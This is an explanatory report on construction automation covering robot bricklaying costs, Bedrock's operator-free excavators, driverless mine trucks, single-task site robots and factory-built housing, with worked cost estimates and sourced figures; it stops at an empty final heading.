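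Speed matters less to Monumental's customers than to SAM100's, because they pay for the finished wall instead of buying the robots. Bricks & Bytes reported that the price is similar to that of a human crew. Monumental bears the cost of slow work and can put more robots on a site to finish sooner. It is unknown whether the company makes money this way, as Bricks & Bytes noted that it had not published its revenue, profit per wall, uptime or cycle time. Investors still put $32 million into Monumental in July 2026. The company plans to use some of the money for its first projects in the United States, according to I amsterdam's *Monumental raises $32 million to scale its construction robots* (2026).

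### The cost of a wall built with a robot

At the Reno building, SAM100 was to lay 60,000 of the 100,000 bricks, according to Builder's *Robot Brick Layer Slashes Construction Time*. The university reported that the brickwork took two to three months instead of four to five.

The 40,000 bricks that the robot could not lay probably limited how much time it saved. Four masons laying 250 bricks a day each would take 100 working days to lay all 100,000, which is close to the original four to five months. The same masons would need 40 working days, or about two months, for the 40,000. The robot needs only about 30 days for its share at 2,000 bricks a day, so a faster robot would not have shortened the job.

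The saving in money can be estimated by combining Reno's division of work with the daily output at Purdue, where Pepper Construction said six to eight masons would otherwise have been needed. The example below assumes:

- A mason costs $60 an hour and a labourer $40, including taxes and benefits.
- Seven masons and three labourers lay 2,650 bricks a day by hand. SAM100 lays the same number with two masons and a labourer, who also do the tending and pointing.
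- The robot costs $500,000, the price that IBTimes UK reported in *Bricklaying robot SAM works four times faster*, and works 150 days a year for five years, which comes to $667 a day.
- Bricks, mortar and scaffolding cost $1.40 per brick either way.
- Set-up takes the robot and its crew two days.

Laying a brick by hand costs $1.63 in labour. Where the robot can work, labour and machine together cost $0.73 per brick, 55 per cent less. But the robot lays only 60 per cent of the bricks, so the average cost falls to $1.09 per brick.

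| Cost per brick, 100,000-brick job | By hand | With SAM100 |
|---|---|---|
| Laying, tending and pointing | $1.63 | $1.09 |
| Materials and scaffolding | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Set-up | none | $0.04 |
| Total | $3.03 | $2.53 |

In this example, the whole wall is about 16 per cent cheaper. The cost of laying falls by 33 per cent, close to the 30 per cent saving that Construction Robotics estimated for masonry firms, according to the Mason Contractors Association of America's *Lay it again, SAM* (2015). Finishing sooner could also cut scaffold hire. If the robot needed five people instead of three, with an extra mason and labourer, the saving on the whole wall would shrink to about 10 per cent. The example also leaves out repairs and interest on the purchase price.

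### Set-up time and small jobs

Set-up costs much the same for a small job as for a large one. If *f* is the share of bricks the robot lays, *h* and *r* are the costs of laying a brick by hand and by robot, *S* is the cost of set-up and *N* is the number of bricks in the job, then

saving per brick = *f* × (*h* − *r*) − *S* ÷ *N*

On the figures above, the robot saves only about 5 per cent on a job of 10,000 bricks, and below roughly 7,200 bricks it costs more than it saves. Many walls are smaller than that. A bricklaying robot has to recover its set-up cost at every site, whereas a factory robot can spread that cost over years of identical work.

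Set-up also takes a larger share of the time the faster the robot lays bricks. When FBR built a house in Dayton, Western Australia, it brought Hadrian to the site the afternoon before and finished the walls in three and a half shifts, according to FBR's *A Digital Construction Journey* (2020). If that afternoon counts as half a shift, set-up took an eighth of the total time, and a machine working 250 shifts a year at that rate could build about 62 houses. If laying took a single shift, as FBR expects for a typical house, set-up would take a third of the time, and the machine could build about 167 houses a year if the next site was always ready. FBR anticipates up to 150, which leaves little time for delays from rain, a late foundation or a long drive.

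### Other reasons robots remain rare

Potter puts much of the blame on mortar. It gets thicker or thinner depending on how someone moves it, and workers mix it on site, so each batch differs. A mason feels the difference and adjusts. SAM100 can spread mortar, but people still have to clean up the joints and occasionally tap a brick level. Hadrian avoids the problem by using adhesive, but this requires suitable blocks and usually a coat of render. Mortar also lets a mason make up for mistakes in the work underneath, for example by thickening the first joint if a foundation is a centimetre out of level. This is much harder with a thin layer of adhesive.

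Contractors are also wary of depending on a new machine. Potter recounts two failures from a book about SAM100's development. On one job, the wall lacked enough bracing for the robot's heavy platform, which slowed the whole project. On another, the masons changed the size of the bricks without warning, so someone had to make a new digital map. Neither problem was a fault in the robot's bricklaying, and both would be minor for a human crew, who could switch to a lighter platform or lay the new bricks.

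Monumental has tried to remove all of the contractor's risk. It quotes a price per brick or per square metre, uses standard materials and lets the client bring back human masons at any point, according to *Can construction robots solve Europe's housing crisis*. "We're selling them a wall," its chief executive, Salar al Khafaji, said. He also argues that robots fill jobs for which there are too few people, and told The Robot Report that bricklayers top the list of labour shortages in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. If he is right, contractors who turn down a slow robot may face delays because they can't find enough bricklayers.

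Even with a very fast bricklaying robot, the rest of the building would still have to wait for other trades. In the University of Michigan's *Remodeling the construction industry* (2021), a director at the American contractor Barton Malow compared this to replacing five cars in a traffic jam with faster ones. On the Reno project, though, finishing the brickwork early let other trades start sooner. The gain depends on whether those trades are free to come early and how much of their work is still done by hand.

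## Autonomous excavators and single-task robots on building sites

Earthwork comes before almost everything else on a building site, because builders have to shape the ground before they can pour a foundation. It also suits automation better than bricklaying does, because the machines already exist, a big job can keep them busy in one place for months, and the next bucket can make up for a half-full one. Several companies are therefore adding sensors and software to ordinary excavators so they can dig with nobody in the cab.

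### How Bedrock automates an excavator

Former engineers from the robotaxi company Waymo founded Bedrock Robotics in San Francisco in 2024. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Bedrock Robotics Excavator* describes the company's kit as a roof rack with eight cameras, GPS and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Computers on the machine and in the cloud process the data. Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, says an excavator is like a five-jointed robot arm on tracks, so Bedrock can use the same training methods as companies that teach robot arms to handle objects.

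A site manager plans the dig. A neural network then works out the shape of the ground from sensor data and moves the tracks, boom and bucket. Each scoop changes the ground, so the software has to keep updating its picture of the site. Bedrock trained the network on tens of thousands of hours of field work, according to *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). Bedrock estimates that a person needs at least five years, or about 10,000 working hours, to master an excavator, so the network has trained on several times as many hours as a newly skilled operator has worked.

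Bedrock advertises that it can install the kit on a contractor's own excavator in a day. But when it launched the service in August 2026, it was using only new machines it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected the kit to be running on customers' equipment by the end of the year. According to *Bedrock Puts Fully Autonomous Cat Excavators To Work*, the machines include the Caterpillar 336 and 352, full-size excavators for bulk digging.

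### Work without an operator since August 2026

On 17 August 2026 Bedrock announced that its excavators were working with empty cabs on three American sites. The sites are a water treatment plant that Sundt Construction is building in Nevada, a large earthwork job run by Champion Site Prep in Texas, and a Zachry Construction project to move 1.2 million cubic yards of earth (about 920,000 cubic metres). The excavators clear ground, cut high areas, fill low ones and make rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. In February Bedrock had aimed to work without operators before the end of the year.

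The customers pay for this work. Dina (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that Bedrock had more than doubled its customers since 2025, adding new ones in Minnesota, Florida, Virginia, Colorado, Missouri and Georgia. Investors valued the company at $4.1 billion in October, up from $1.75 billion in February. One new partner, Haydon, is using the system for earthwork on a remote site in Texas and plans to test it on trenches.

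Trenching is harder than bulk digging because a trench has to follow a set line at a set depth, a distinction made in Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). A trench is also more likely to run close to buried pipes and cables, and a mistake such as cutting through a gas main can't be undone. Other companies have automated trenching on open land, where there is less to hit. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* notes that the contractor Bechtel has used excavators from Built Robotics to dig trenches for solar farms in Texas. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a similar add-on system that can trench by itself or with an operator inside to supervise. The system comes with a remote monitoring service, so people remain involved even when the cab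 is empty.

### Keeping people away from the bucket

Bedrock's main safety measure is to stop the machine. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the excavator halts until the area is clear, then restarts by itself. It also stops if the software detects a fault, and it works autonomously only in conditions that Bedrock has approved in advance, its chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive. An excavator on firm ground can stop without falling over, an advantage over a legged humanoid.

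Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* reports Bedrock's claim that the machines need no physical barriers. During earlier supervised work, Sofman also cited geofencing, a virtual boundary that keeps the machine inside a set area. Geofencing costs much less than the fences around Agility's Digit, but it doesn't keep people out, so safety depends on how reliably the sensors detect them.

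The excavator also has to react to people in time. If it turns at 6 revolutions a minute, a bucket 9 metres from the turning point moves at 2π × 9 × 6 ÷ 60, or about 5.7 metres a second. With a half-second delay between detecting a person and braking, the bucket would travel nearly 3 metres before it began to slow down. The stopping zone therefore has to be wide, but a wider zone causes more stops. Six 90-second stops an hour would take up 15 per cent of the machine's working time.

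The excavator has to load trucks, so it can't keep clear of all vehicles. Its software must distinguish the truck it is filling from a passing water truck, and notice if the driver gets out. The Rundown AI's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* argues that judging this safeguard would require evidence on detection and stopping over time, along with operating hours, incidents and near misses. A few months of work on a handful of sites is too short a record to show that severe accidents are rare.

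### Output and human help

Bedrock's largest published figure for work done comes from before it removed the operators. In 2025 its excavators, under human supervision, loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock into trucks for Sundt at a 130-acre factory site near Phoenix, Arizona. That was about 9 per cent of the roughly 700,000 cubic yards Sundt planned to move there. Dan Green, Sundt's senior project manager, said Bedrock's excavators accounted for about 10 per cent of the equipment use on the site.

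These two percentages may not be comparable, so they are weak evidence that the robots were nearly as productive as the other excavators. The 700,000 was the plan for the whole project, and Green may have been describing the machines' share at one moment. Peterson later gave 10 per cent as the share of the work done, which suggests that the two figures are the same estimate. The total is also modest for such large machines. One excavator loading 250 cubic yards an hour would load 65,000 in 260 hours, or about 22 of Sundt's 12-hour days.

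Bedrock has published the size of the projects but not how much of the earth its operatorless excavators have moved. A spokesperson told Fox News in September, according to The Rundown AI, that the machines' output was approaching that of a human operator and that they rarely needed remote help. Bedrock measures output in cubic yards per shift, which would be a good basis for comparison if it released the numbers.

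Peterson said the machine monitors its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". The labour saved depends on how often it calls. If each excavator needs six minutes of help an hour, one person could in theory look after ten, but fewer in practice because two may need help at once. At 30 minutes an hour, one person could look after only two. Bedrock also sends field teams to keep the machines running, and will spend some of the $600 million it raised in October on more teams.

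Even a perfect driverless excavator would remove only some of the labour from a digging job. People drove the trucks at the Phoenix site. If four trucks served each excavator, automating the excavator would remove one person from a team of five. Bedrock says excavators often make up a quarter of a contractor's fleet. If a quarter of America's 302,000 construction equipment operators drive them, that is about 75,000 people, or just over 1 per cent of the country's construction workers. Bedrock intends to automate dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders next. Sofman also wants the machines to work at night, when few operators are on site, which could shorten a project even if each machine were slower than a person.

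### The shortage of operators

Contractors are interested in these machines partly because operators are hard to find, especially for remote sites. Green told Equipment World (*Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*) that the biggest challenge was keeping experienced operators interested during months of repetitive digging. In Phoenix, Sundt moved these operators to more difficult work and had several help train the software.

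Claims about the size of the shortage deserve some caution. In an account of the August launch, Oitzman writes that 20 per cent of construction workers are over 55 and that more than 40 per cent will retire within five years. Both can be true only if at least half of those about to retire are 55 or younger now. A firmer figure, from the construction safety centre CPWR via The Rundown AI, is that 23 per cent of equipment operators were 55 or older in 2023. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America and the training body NCCER, 42 per cent of contractors reported delays caused by worker shortages, but 37 per cent had cut their own workforce by at least 5 per cent. The need for machines to fill vacancies therefore varies between firms.

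### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies have used driverless vehicles for much longer than builders have. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu launched the first commercial system in 2008 and put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service at a Nevada gold mine in 2026, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. That truck carries 290 tonnes. Caterpillar entered the market in 2013 and had 690 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2024, according to CCE Online News.

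Mining Technology published the research firm GlobalData's count of driverless mine trucks by country:

| Country | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 |

Canada had 344 autonomous trucks in July 2025, and Chile had 208. China's fleet almost quadrupled in a year, after the technology had spread slowly for most of two decades. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 of the trucks.

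A mine is outdoors, but its owner can make it fairly structured. The trucks drive the same few roads for years, so the owner can map the roads, restrict who uses them and fit every other vehicle with a tracking device. A fleet of hundreds also spreads the cost of the control room. A building site may last only months, and the people on it work for many different firms. The truck's job is also simpler than an excavator's, because the truck follows a road and tips its load, while the excavator changes the ground it is working on.

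Caterpillar says in *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) that its driverless trucks had moved more than 8.6 billion tonnes with no reported injuries by September 2024. Accidents with driverless trucks do happen, however. PACE, an Australian engineering magazine, reported a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver, which slightly hurt the cart's driver and significantly damaged the truck. The cart had a screen that showed the paths of nearby trucks, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do. The mine's procedures for changing the roads in the control system were also inadequate.

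This kind of accident matters most for building sites, because it involved a person and a machine sharing a road whose layout had changed. The state regulator WorkSafe WA's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, warns of additional risks when a mine combines driverless machines with ones that people drive. On a building site the two nearly always work together, and the roads change as the job goes on.

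Quarries may be a step between mines and building sites. Luck Stone's Bull Run plant in Virginia, the first quarry to use Caterpillar's driverless trucks, moved more than two million tons in the first year, again with no reported injuries, according to Caterpillar's *Tackle Your Toughest Jobsite Challenges*. Caterpillar is now developing driverless loaders, bulldozers, excavators and soil compactors for construction.

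### Layout, drilling, drywall and rebar

Until recently, small machines that repeat one task have done better on building sites than big, ambitious ones, according to Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*. Four of them show how the work divides between the robot and the crew:

| Task | What the robot does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Floor layout (Dusty Robotics) | Prints the positions of walls, pipes and other parts on a concrete floor | Check the digital plan, sweep the floor, set up the surveying equipment, build everything |
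| Ceiling drilling (Hilti's Jaibot) | Finds the planned positions and drills the holes | Drive the robot from one area to the next, hang the pipes, ducts and cable trays |
| Drywall finishing (Canvas) | Sprays filler over the joints between boards and sands it smooth | Hang and tape the boards, finish tight corners, touch up |
| Rebar tying (TyBot) | Finds where steel bars cross and ties them together with wire | Carry and place the steel, tie enough crossings to hold it still, reload the wire |

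Dusty's robot prints the building plan on the floor, replacing a tape measure and a chalk line. A surveying instrument on a tripod tracks the robot with a laser as it drives, which avoids the drift that would occur if the robot only counted turns of its wheels. Dusty advertises an accuracy of one-sixteenth of an inch, or 1.6 millimetres. That is easily good enough for a partition wall, but it only describes how closely the print matches the plan, so if the designer has put a wall 10 centimetres too far to the left, the robot will print it there. The larger benefit may be that every trade's marks come from the same plan, so a plumber and an electrician are less likely to claim the same space.

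Jaibot uses similar tracking to position the holes it drills in ceilings. A worker drives it to roughly the right place by remote control, and its arm drills every planned hole within reach. Drilling overhead strains the neck and shoulders and showers the worker with concrete dust, so there is a good case for using the machine even if it is no faster than a person. Drilling is only part of the job, however, which limits how much labour the robot can save. Suppose a crew spends 100 hours installing pipes under a ceiling, 25 of them on marking and drilling. If the robot does that work but needs an operator for 8 hours, the crew saves 17 hours. Even a robot that drilled instantly could save no more than 25.

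Much of the time it takes to finish drywall goes on waiting for filler to dry. A crew usually applies several coats and lets each one dry, often overnight, before sanding. When Canvas introduced its drywall robot in 2020, it claimed the machine could cut a job of about a week to about two days, mainly by spraying one thicker coat, which reduces drying time. A crew with spraying equipment or fast-setting filler could save some of that time without a robot. Sanding is the dustiest part of the work, and a robot with a vacuum on its sander keeps much of that dust out of people's lungs.

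TyBot, from the Pennsylvania company Advanced Construction Robotics, ties steel reinforcing bars together, mainly on bridge decks. It hangs from a gantry that rolls on rails along both sides of the deck, and a camera finds the points where the bars cross. The company advertises about 1,100 ties an hour. A bridge deck 12 metres wide and 60 metres long, with bars every 15 centimetres in both directions, has about 32,500 crossings in each layer of steel. If the engineer wants half of them tied, one person working at ten seconds per tie would need about 45 hours for each layer.

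If workers tie a tenth of those by hand to hold the steel in place, the robot can tie the rest in about 13 hours with one person watching. That saves around 27 hours of stooping work per layer, not counting the time to set up the gantry. Workers still have to carry and place the bars, which is also heavy work.

The speed and accuracy figures for these four robots are their makers' claims, and none of them measures injuries. A robot that does the dustiest or most awkward part of a job should reduce injuries, but proving it would require comparing injuries per hour worked on similar projects with and without the robot.

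All four robots also work best in large new buildings or on long bridges. The layout and drilling robots need an accurate digital plan, which most old houses lack. Like bricklaying robots, they also need time to set up, which takes up a larger share of a small job.

### How many contractors use robots

Contractors' use of robots on building sites more than doubled in 2026, according to a report from BuiltWorlds, an industry network for construction technology. The trade magazine Contractor (2026), which covered the report in August, attributes the increase to accuracy, safety and productivity.

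If the share of firms using robots doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, four-fifths would still use none. The figure also depends on what counts as use. If firms are counted for having used any robot, a contractor that rented a layout printer for one week counts the same as one that uses it on every floor. Including drones and inspection robots would raise the total further. BuiltWorlds also deals with firms interested in new technology, so the firms it surveys may adopt robots sooner than a typical small builder.

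The survey result fits Bedrock's growth in customers and the investment in its rivals. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a $200 million funding round in August for the Swiss company Gravis Robotics, which also automates existing excavators. But counts of firms and investments don't measure how much work the robots do. Even Sundt, an enthusiastic early customer, gave robots only about a tenth of the digging at Phoenix. Robots' share of working hours or finished floor area would be a much better measure of how far they could replace construction workers.

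### Humanoids on building sites

No humanoid appears to have done paid construction work on a building site by early December 2026. Researchers at Japan's national institute AIST showed a humanoid fixing plasterboard to a wall in 2018, but the humanoids with paying customers work in factories and warehouses.

Zinova, a start-up in San Jose, California, recently demonstrated a robot that uses power tools without human-like hands. Koetsier (2026), in *Construction Robots Just Took A Giant Leap Forward*, explains that many power tools have the same pistol grip and trigger. Zinova's gripper clamps onto the handle and pulls the trigger, while a sensor measures force, twisting and vibration so that the robot can respond when a drill bit starts to jam. This supports Rodney Brooks's argument that robots need more than pictures to do skilled work.

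In Zinova's video, the robot makes a six-by-six-foot "tilt-up" concrete panel, the kind that builders cast flat on the ground and then lift upright with a crane. It fixes wood in place, drills, installs rebar and smooths the concrete. Doing these four jobs in a row is much closer to a construction worker's day than printing lines is. Koetsier calls it arguably the best claim so far to a general-purpose construction robot. But this is one small panel in the company's own video, which doesn't show how many attempts came before it or how the robot would cope with a wall fifty times larger on a muddy site.

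Legged robots on building sites mostly collect information. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot walks around sites to inspect, map and monitor them. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes FieldAI software that lets robots move through changing sites without GPS or a stored map. This is useful progress on navigation, which humanoids would also need, but doing manual work on site would be a harder problem for them.

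### Electrical, plumbing and repair work

Robots already do some of the preparation for electricians and plumbers, such as printing where a pipe will go and drilling the holes for its supports. No robot in regular use on building sites appears to do the following jobs:

- **Electrical work:** pulling cable through conduit and wall cavities, connecting wires inside a distribution board, fitting sockets and lights, and tracing a fault in a circuit.
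- **Plumbing:** joining pipes in place inside walls and under floors, connecting sinks, toilets and boilers, and finding and fixing a leak.
- **Repair and renovation:** opening up an old wall without damaging what is behind it, replacing rotten timber, and patching a surface to match the rest.

These jobs combine several things that are difficult for robots. Cable is limp, like the wire harness in a car, and an electrician has to push it through a hole they can't see into. Pipes run through spaces that weren't designed for a robot with a camera on its head. The worker often has to diagnose the problem before choosing a tool, and an error such as a loose connection may stay hidden until it starts a fire. Repairs are also small and vary, so a robot that needed a new plan or a few hundred demonstrations for each one would cost far more than the repair.

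Utility companies send remotely controlled machines into sewers and gas mains to cut openings or seal joints, because people can't fit inside and digging up the street is expensive. A pipe is a simple, known shape, and an operator watching through a camera makes the decisions.

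## Building houses in factories

Bedrock and Dusty Robotics take their machines to the building site, while other companies move the work into factories, a structured setting where ordinary industrial robots already do well. In prefabrication, a factory makes large parts of a building and a crew joins them together on site. Builders in Sweden and Japan have worked this way for decades, but prefabrication remains a small part of American construction despite repeated attempts to expand it.

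### Panels and whole rooms

Some factories make flat panels for walls, floors and roofs. Others make whole rooms, a method known as volumetric construction. The rooms often leave the factory with the bathroom, wiring and paint already in place, and a crane stacks them on the foundation.

An automated plant for timber wall panels usually works like this:

1. A computer-controlled saw cuts the beams to the lengths in a digital drawing.
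2. A framing machine holds the upright beams between the top and bottom ones and nails them together.
3. A robot or a moving gantry fixes boards to the frame and cuts openings for windows and doors.
4. A tilting table turns the panel over so that machines or workers can add insulation and close the other side.
5. Workers fit windows, cables and pipes, and seal the joints.

Machines do most of the cutting, lifting and nailing of stiff parts, while people handle flexible or awkward ones, much as in a car plant. Few house factories are close to full automation.

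Robot arms can also build less regular frames. For the DFAB HOUSE, a Swiss research building, one arm guided each beam through a saw and a second drilled the holes for the joints in 2018, according to Empa's *Digital prefabricated timber modules for "DFAB HOUSE"*. Companies now sell similar systems. Robot Today's *Construction Robots* lists AUAR, a British company whose small robotic factories can each make one timber shell for a home in 12 hours and 180 a year. These figures are consistent for a factory that makes one shell at a time and runs about one eight-hour shift every weekday, but Robot Today does not give a source for either. The shell does not include the foundations, plumbing, wiring or interior.

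### The long fall in construction productivity

The main argument for moving construction indoors is that building on site has not become more efficient. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) found that value added per worker in US construction was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is the worth of an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys, adjusted here for construction prices. Part-time staff were counted as fractions of a full-time worker. On the same measure, manufacturing productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

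The result depends heavily on the adjustment for prices. From 1970 construction prices rose 5.47 per cent a year, compared with 3.37 per cent for the whole economy. If the construction index counts improvements in buildings as price increases, it understates output. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the economy-wide index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in general.

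To avoid the problem, they counted homes. Builders completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. For flats, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. Houses also became larger, so they repeated the calculation with floor area. By this measure, the productivity of single-family builders rose by about 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy, and builders of flats showed no clear change.

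Houses per employee is also a flawed measure. At 2.35 houses per employee a year, one person would finish a house in about five months, so the employment figures probably leave out most subcontractors. If builders now do more of the work with their own staff, houses per employee could fall with no loss of efficiency. Goolsbee and Syverson note that less use of subcontractors could partly explain another trend they found, that construction firms do a growing share of the work themselves.

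Other economists have mostly confirmed that productivity growth was weak, though not that productivity fell by 40 per cent. In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Garcia and Molloy (2023, revised 2025) estimated how far unmeasured quality improvements could have distorted the price index. Even under generous assumptions, the distortion was too small to change this conclusion. Earlier studies that built better price indices for parts of the industry found smaller falls, and in some cases modest growth. Potter (2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that value added per hour in construction rose by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing.

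A lack of equipment does not seem to be the cause. Construction's capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, slightly faster than the whole economy's, so more machines alone may not help if the work stays organised as it is. American builders have not moved towards buying finished parts either. Buying ready-made walls would tend to raise the share of their revenue spent on materials and services from other firms, but that share fell from 60.5 per cent in the early 1950s to 48.9 per cent in the late 2010s.

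### Katerra

Katerra, an American company started in 2015 by founders from the electronics industry, tried to reorganise all of the work at once. It planned to cut costs by buying and making building products the way electronics companies buy components. According to Buildings & Cities, developers' architects preferred products they already knew, so Katerra bought architecture, engineering and contracting firms to design and construct buildings that used its own products. By the time it failed, it was making design software, windows and air-conditioning systems and providing cleaning services, according to Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*.

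Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. Construction Dive reported that it had spent more than $2 billion of investors' money, while GlobeSt's *Katerra's Bankruptcy* (2021) put the total invested at nearly $3 billion, including about $1.4 billion from SoftBank's Vision Fund. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Katerra estimated in its court filing that it had liabilities of between $1 billion and $10 billion and assets of no more than $1 billion. Construction Dive reported that Katerra later raised $50 million by selling a factory in Washington state and $21.25 million from its Californian assets. The two sums together equal about 3.5 per cent of the $2 billion in reported spending.

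Katerra's failure is weak evidence about whether a factory can make walls cheaply, because GlobeSt also points to overexpansion, the pandemic, questions about accounting and investors who withdrew their support. The failure is better evidence of the risk in owning every step. A company that makes the windows, designs the building and employs the contractor needs enough orders to keep all three operations busy, and a delay in one holds up the others.

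### Factory housing in Sweden and Japan

Most new detached houses in Sweden arrive on site as prefabricated timber parts. Winters are long, timber is plentiful, and builders have spent decades refining much the same wall panels. Some companies, such as Lindbäcks, make whole rooms for blocks of flats.

In Japan, Sekisui Heim began selling houses made of steel-framed boxes in the early 1970s, and Toyota entered the business in 1975. Japanese owners often replace a house after a few decades, which creates repeat demand. The companies sell directly to households and obtain national approval for a whole building system, so they don't have to negotiate every detail with each town.

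These companies expanded from one type of house that people were already buying, while Katerra entered a dozen lines of business in six years. Japanese makers compete on quality, earthquake resistance and after-sales service, and their houses tend to cost at least as much as those built by local carpenters. After half a century, the makers still build only a minority of new Japanese homes.

### Why fewer hours on site may not make a house cheaper

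Makers of factory housing often advertise savings in time and cost, but these are usually targets for a whole system, not measurements against a matching conventional building. A simple calculation shows why the saving in money can be much smaller than the saving in site labour. Let *L* be the cost of the site labour that the factory removes from each house, *W* the factory wages per house, *T* the cost of transport and cranes, *F* the factory's fixed cost per year and *N* the number of houses it makes in a year. Then

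saving per house = *L* − *W* − *T* − *F* ÷ *N*

Suppose a house costs $300,000 to build, not counting land, and $105,000 of that is site labour. A factory replaces half of the site labour, so the saving, *L*, is $52,500 per house. The factory spends $25,000 per house on wages and $8,000 on transport and cranes, plus $6 million a year on rent, machines and permanent staff. A second factory uses more robots, which halve its wages to $12,500 per house but raise its fixed costs to $10 million a year.

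| Houses per year | Saving per house, first factory | Saving per house, factory with more robots |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $9,500 | $15,300 |
| 400 | $4,500 | $7,000 |
| 300 | −$500 | −$1,300 |
| 200 | −$10,500 | −$18,000 |

Both factories halve the labour on site, but even in the table's best case a house is only about 5 per cent cheaper. Both need to sell a little over 300 houses a year to break even. With robots, a factory gains more when orders are plentiful and loses more when they are not.

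Demand for housing varies a lot over time. American housing starts fell by nearly three-quarters between 2005 and 2009. A fall of that size would cut the first factory's output from 600 houses a year to about 160 and raise its fixed cost per house from $10,000 to about $37,500. A conventional builder in the same slump can lay off its crews and stop hiring subcontractors, which is hard on the workers but reduces the firm's costs.

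Transport costs depend on whether a factory makes whole rooms or flat panels. A flat of 72 square metres might travel as two boxes, each 3 metres wide, 12 metres long and 3 metres high, with a total volume of 216 cubic metres. The same walls and floor, stacked flat, would fill only about 50 cubic metres. The boxes are also wider than a normal lorry load, so they may need permits and escorts. A factory that makes whole rooms does more of the work indoors, but transport costs mean its customers have to be closer to the factory.

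Local rules add to the cost. American states and cities adopt and amend their own building codes, so a wall that passes in one place may need changes in another. The exception is the "manufactured home", which is built in a factory on a permanent steel frame and follows a single federal code.

Some of the work can't move indoors. At a housing project in Mannheim, Germany, the contractor Implenia used timber frames for the outer walls and large timber slabs for the ceilings. But the foundations, basements, staircase cores and walls between flats are reinforced concrete, according to Implenia's *Spinelli residential quarter*. Crews also have to connect the pipes and cables of neighbouring parts on site and make the joints watertight and fire-resistant. If a foundation is two centimetres out, accurate factory panels won't fit without adjustment.

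Time is the more dependable saving, because the factory can make walls while the crew pours the foundations. If the builder borrows $300,000 at 7 per cent and has drawn half of it on average, finishing six months sooner saves about $5,250 in interest, less than 2 per cent of the cost. An owner who can collect rent six months earlier gains more. But factories often want payment before the parts reach the site, so the builder may have to borrow some of the money earlier.

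### All3 in Koblenz

All3, a company with research centres in London and Belgrade, wants to automate building sites as well as factories. Its software designs a building, factory robots cut and assemble custom timber parts, and a four-legged robot called Mantis is supposed to put them together on site. All3 argues that earlier prefabrication companies depended on identical units, which rarely fit crowded city plots. Its chief executive, Rodion Shishkov, told The Infinite Loop (*AI is moving onto the construction site*, 2026) that every building has to suit its plot, the regulations and the limits of today's robots.

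Most of this is still a plan:

| Project | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four-storey test building in Belgrade | Built in autumn 2025 |
| One Mantis working autonomously | Achieved, according to All3 |
| Several Mantis robots working together | Research project, from August 2026 to August 2027 |
| Small flats in Koblenz, Germany | Work due to start in early 2027 |
| Healthcare centre with four flats in Simmozheim, Germany | Contract announced on 3 December 2026 |

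All3 (2026) says the Belgrade building successfully validated its system but does not say what share of it robots assembled. In August 2026 All3 wrote that Mantis would "soon" assemble components on site, which suggests that people did most of the assembly in Belgrade. People will also do some of the work in Koblenz. All3 has promised a fleet of robots for its German projects in 2027, but its research on making them work together is due to end months after the Koblenz project is due to start.

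All3 has already missed one schedule. Berlinboxx's *All3 kooperiert mit BHN Karlshorst Living für erstes Wohnprojekt in Berlin* reported that All3's first Berlin project would start in late 2025 and finish by mid-2026. On 20 August 2026 All3 was still waiting to break ground on its first building in Germany.

All3's Mantis robot can carry up to 100 kilograms and reach 4 metres, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026). All3 builds mainly with cross-laminated timber, which is made of layers of boards glued at right angles and weighs roughly 480 kilograms per cubic metre. A 100-kilogram panel 10 centimetres thick would cover only about two square metres. A wall panel of the same thickness measuring 3 by 6 metres would weigh about 860 kilograms, and carrying it would take nine robots. All3 will therefore need a crane for large panels,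 or it will have to use smaller parts, which would leave more joints to make on site. SCALAR, a European research project described on CORDIS, plans to use automated cranes for transport and rough positioning, and smaller machines for the rest of the work.

All3's savings are targets. In August it put the cost reduction at up to 10 per cent, and two weeks later at up to 30 per cent. Both times it promised projects up to 50 per cent shorter. On the $300,000 house above, a 30 per cent saving would be $90,000, or 86 per cent of the cost of all site labour. To save that much, All3 would also have to cut the cost of design, materials or borrowing.

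All3's competitors do not depend on a walking robot. The German contractor ZÜBLIN has already built 34 subsidised flats near Stuttgart with its own timber system, according to STRABAG's *The serial timber-hybrid construction system for urban housing*, and GROPYUS plans to start a project of about 5,850 square metres in Hamburg in 2027. All3 has not published how many robots it will use in Koblenz, which tasks they will do first or how it will measure the savings. The most useful figure would be total labour hours per square metre, in the factory and on site, compared with the same figure for a building that a crew assembled with a crane.

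## How the cases compare

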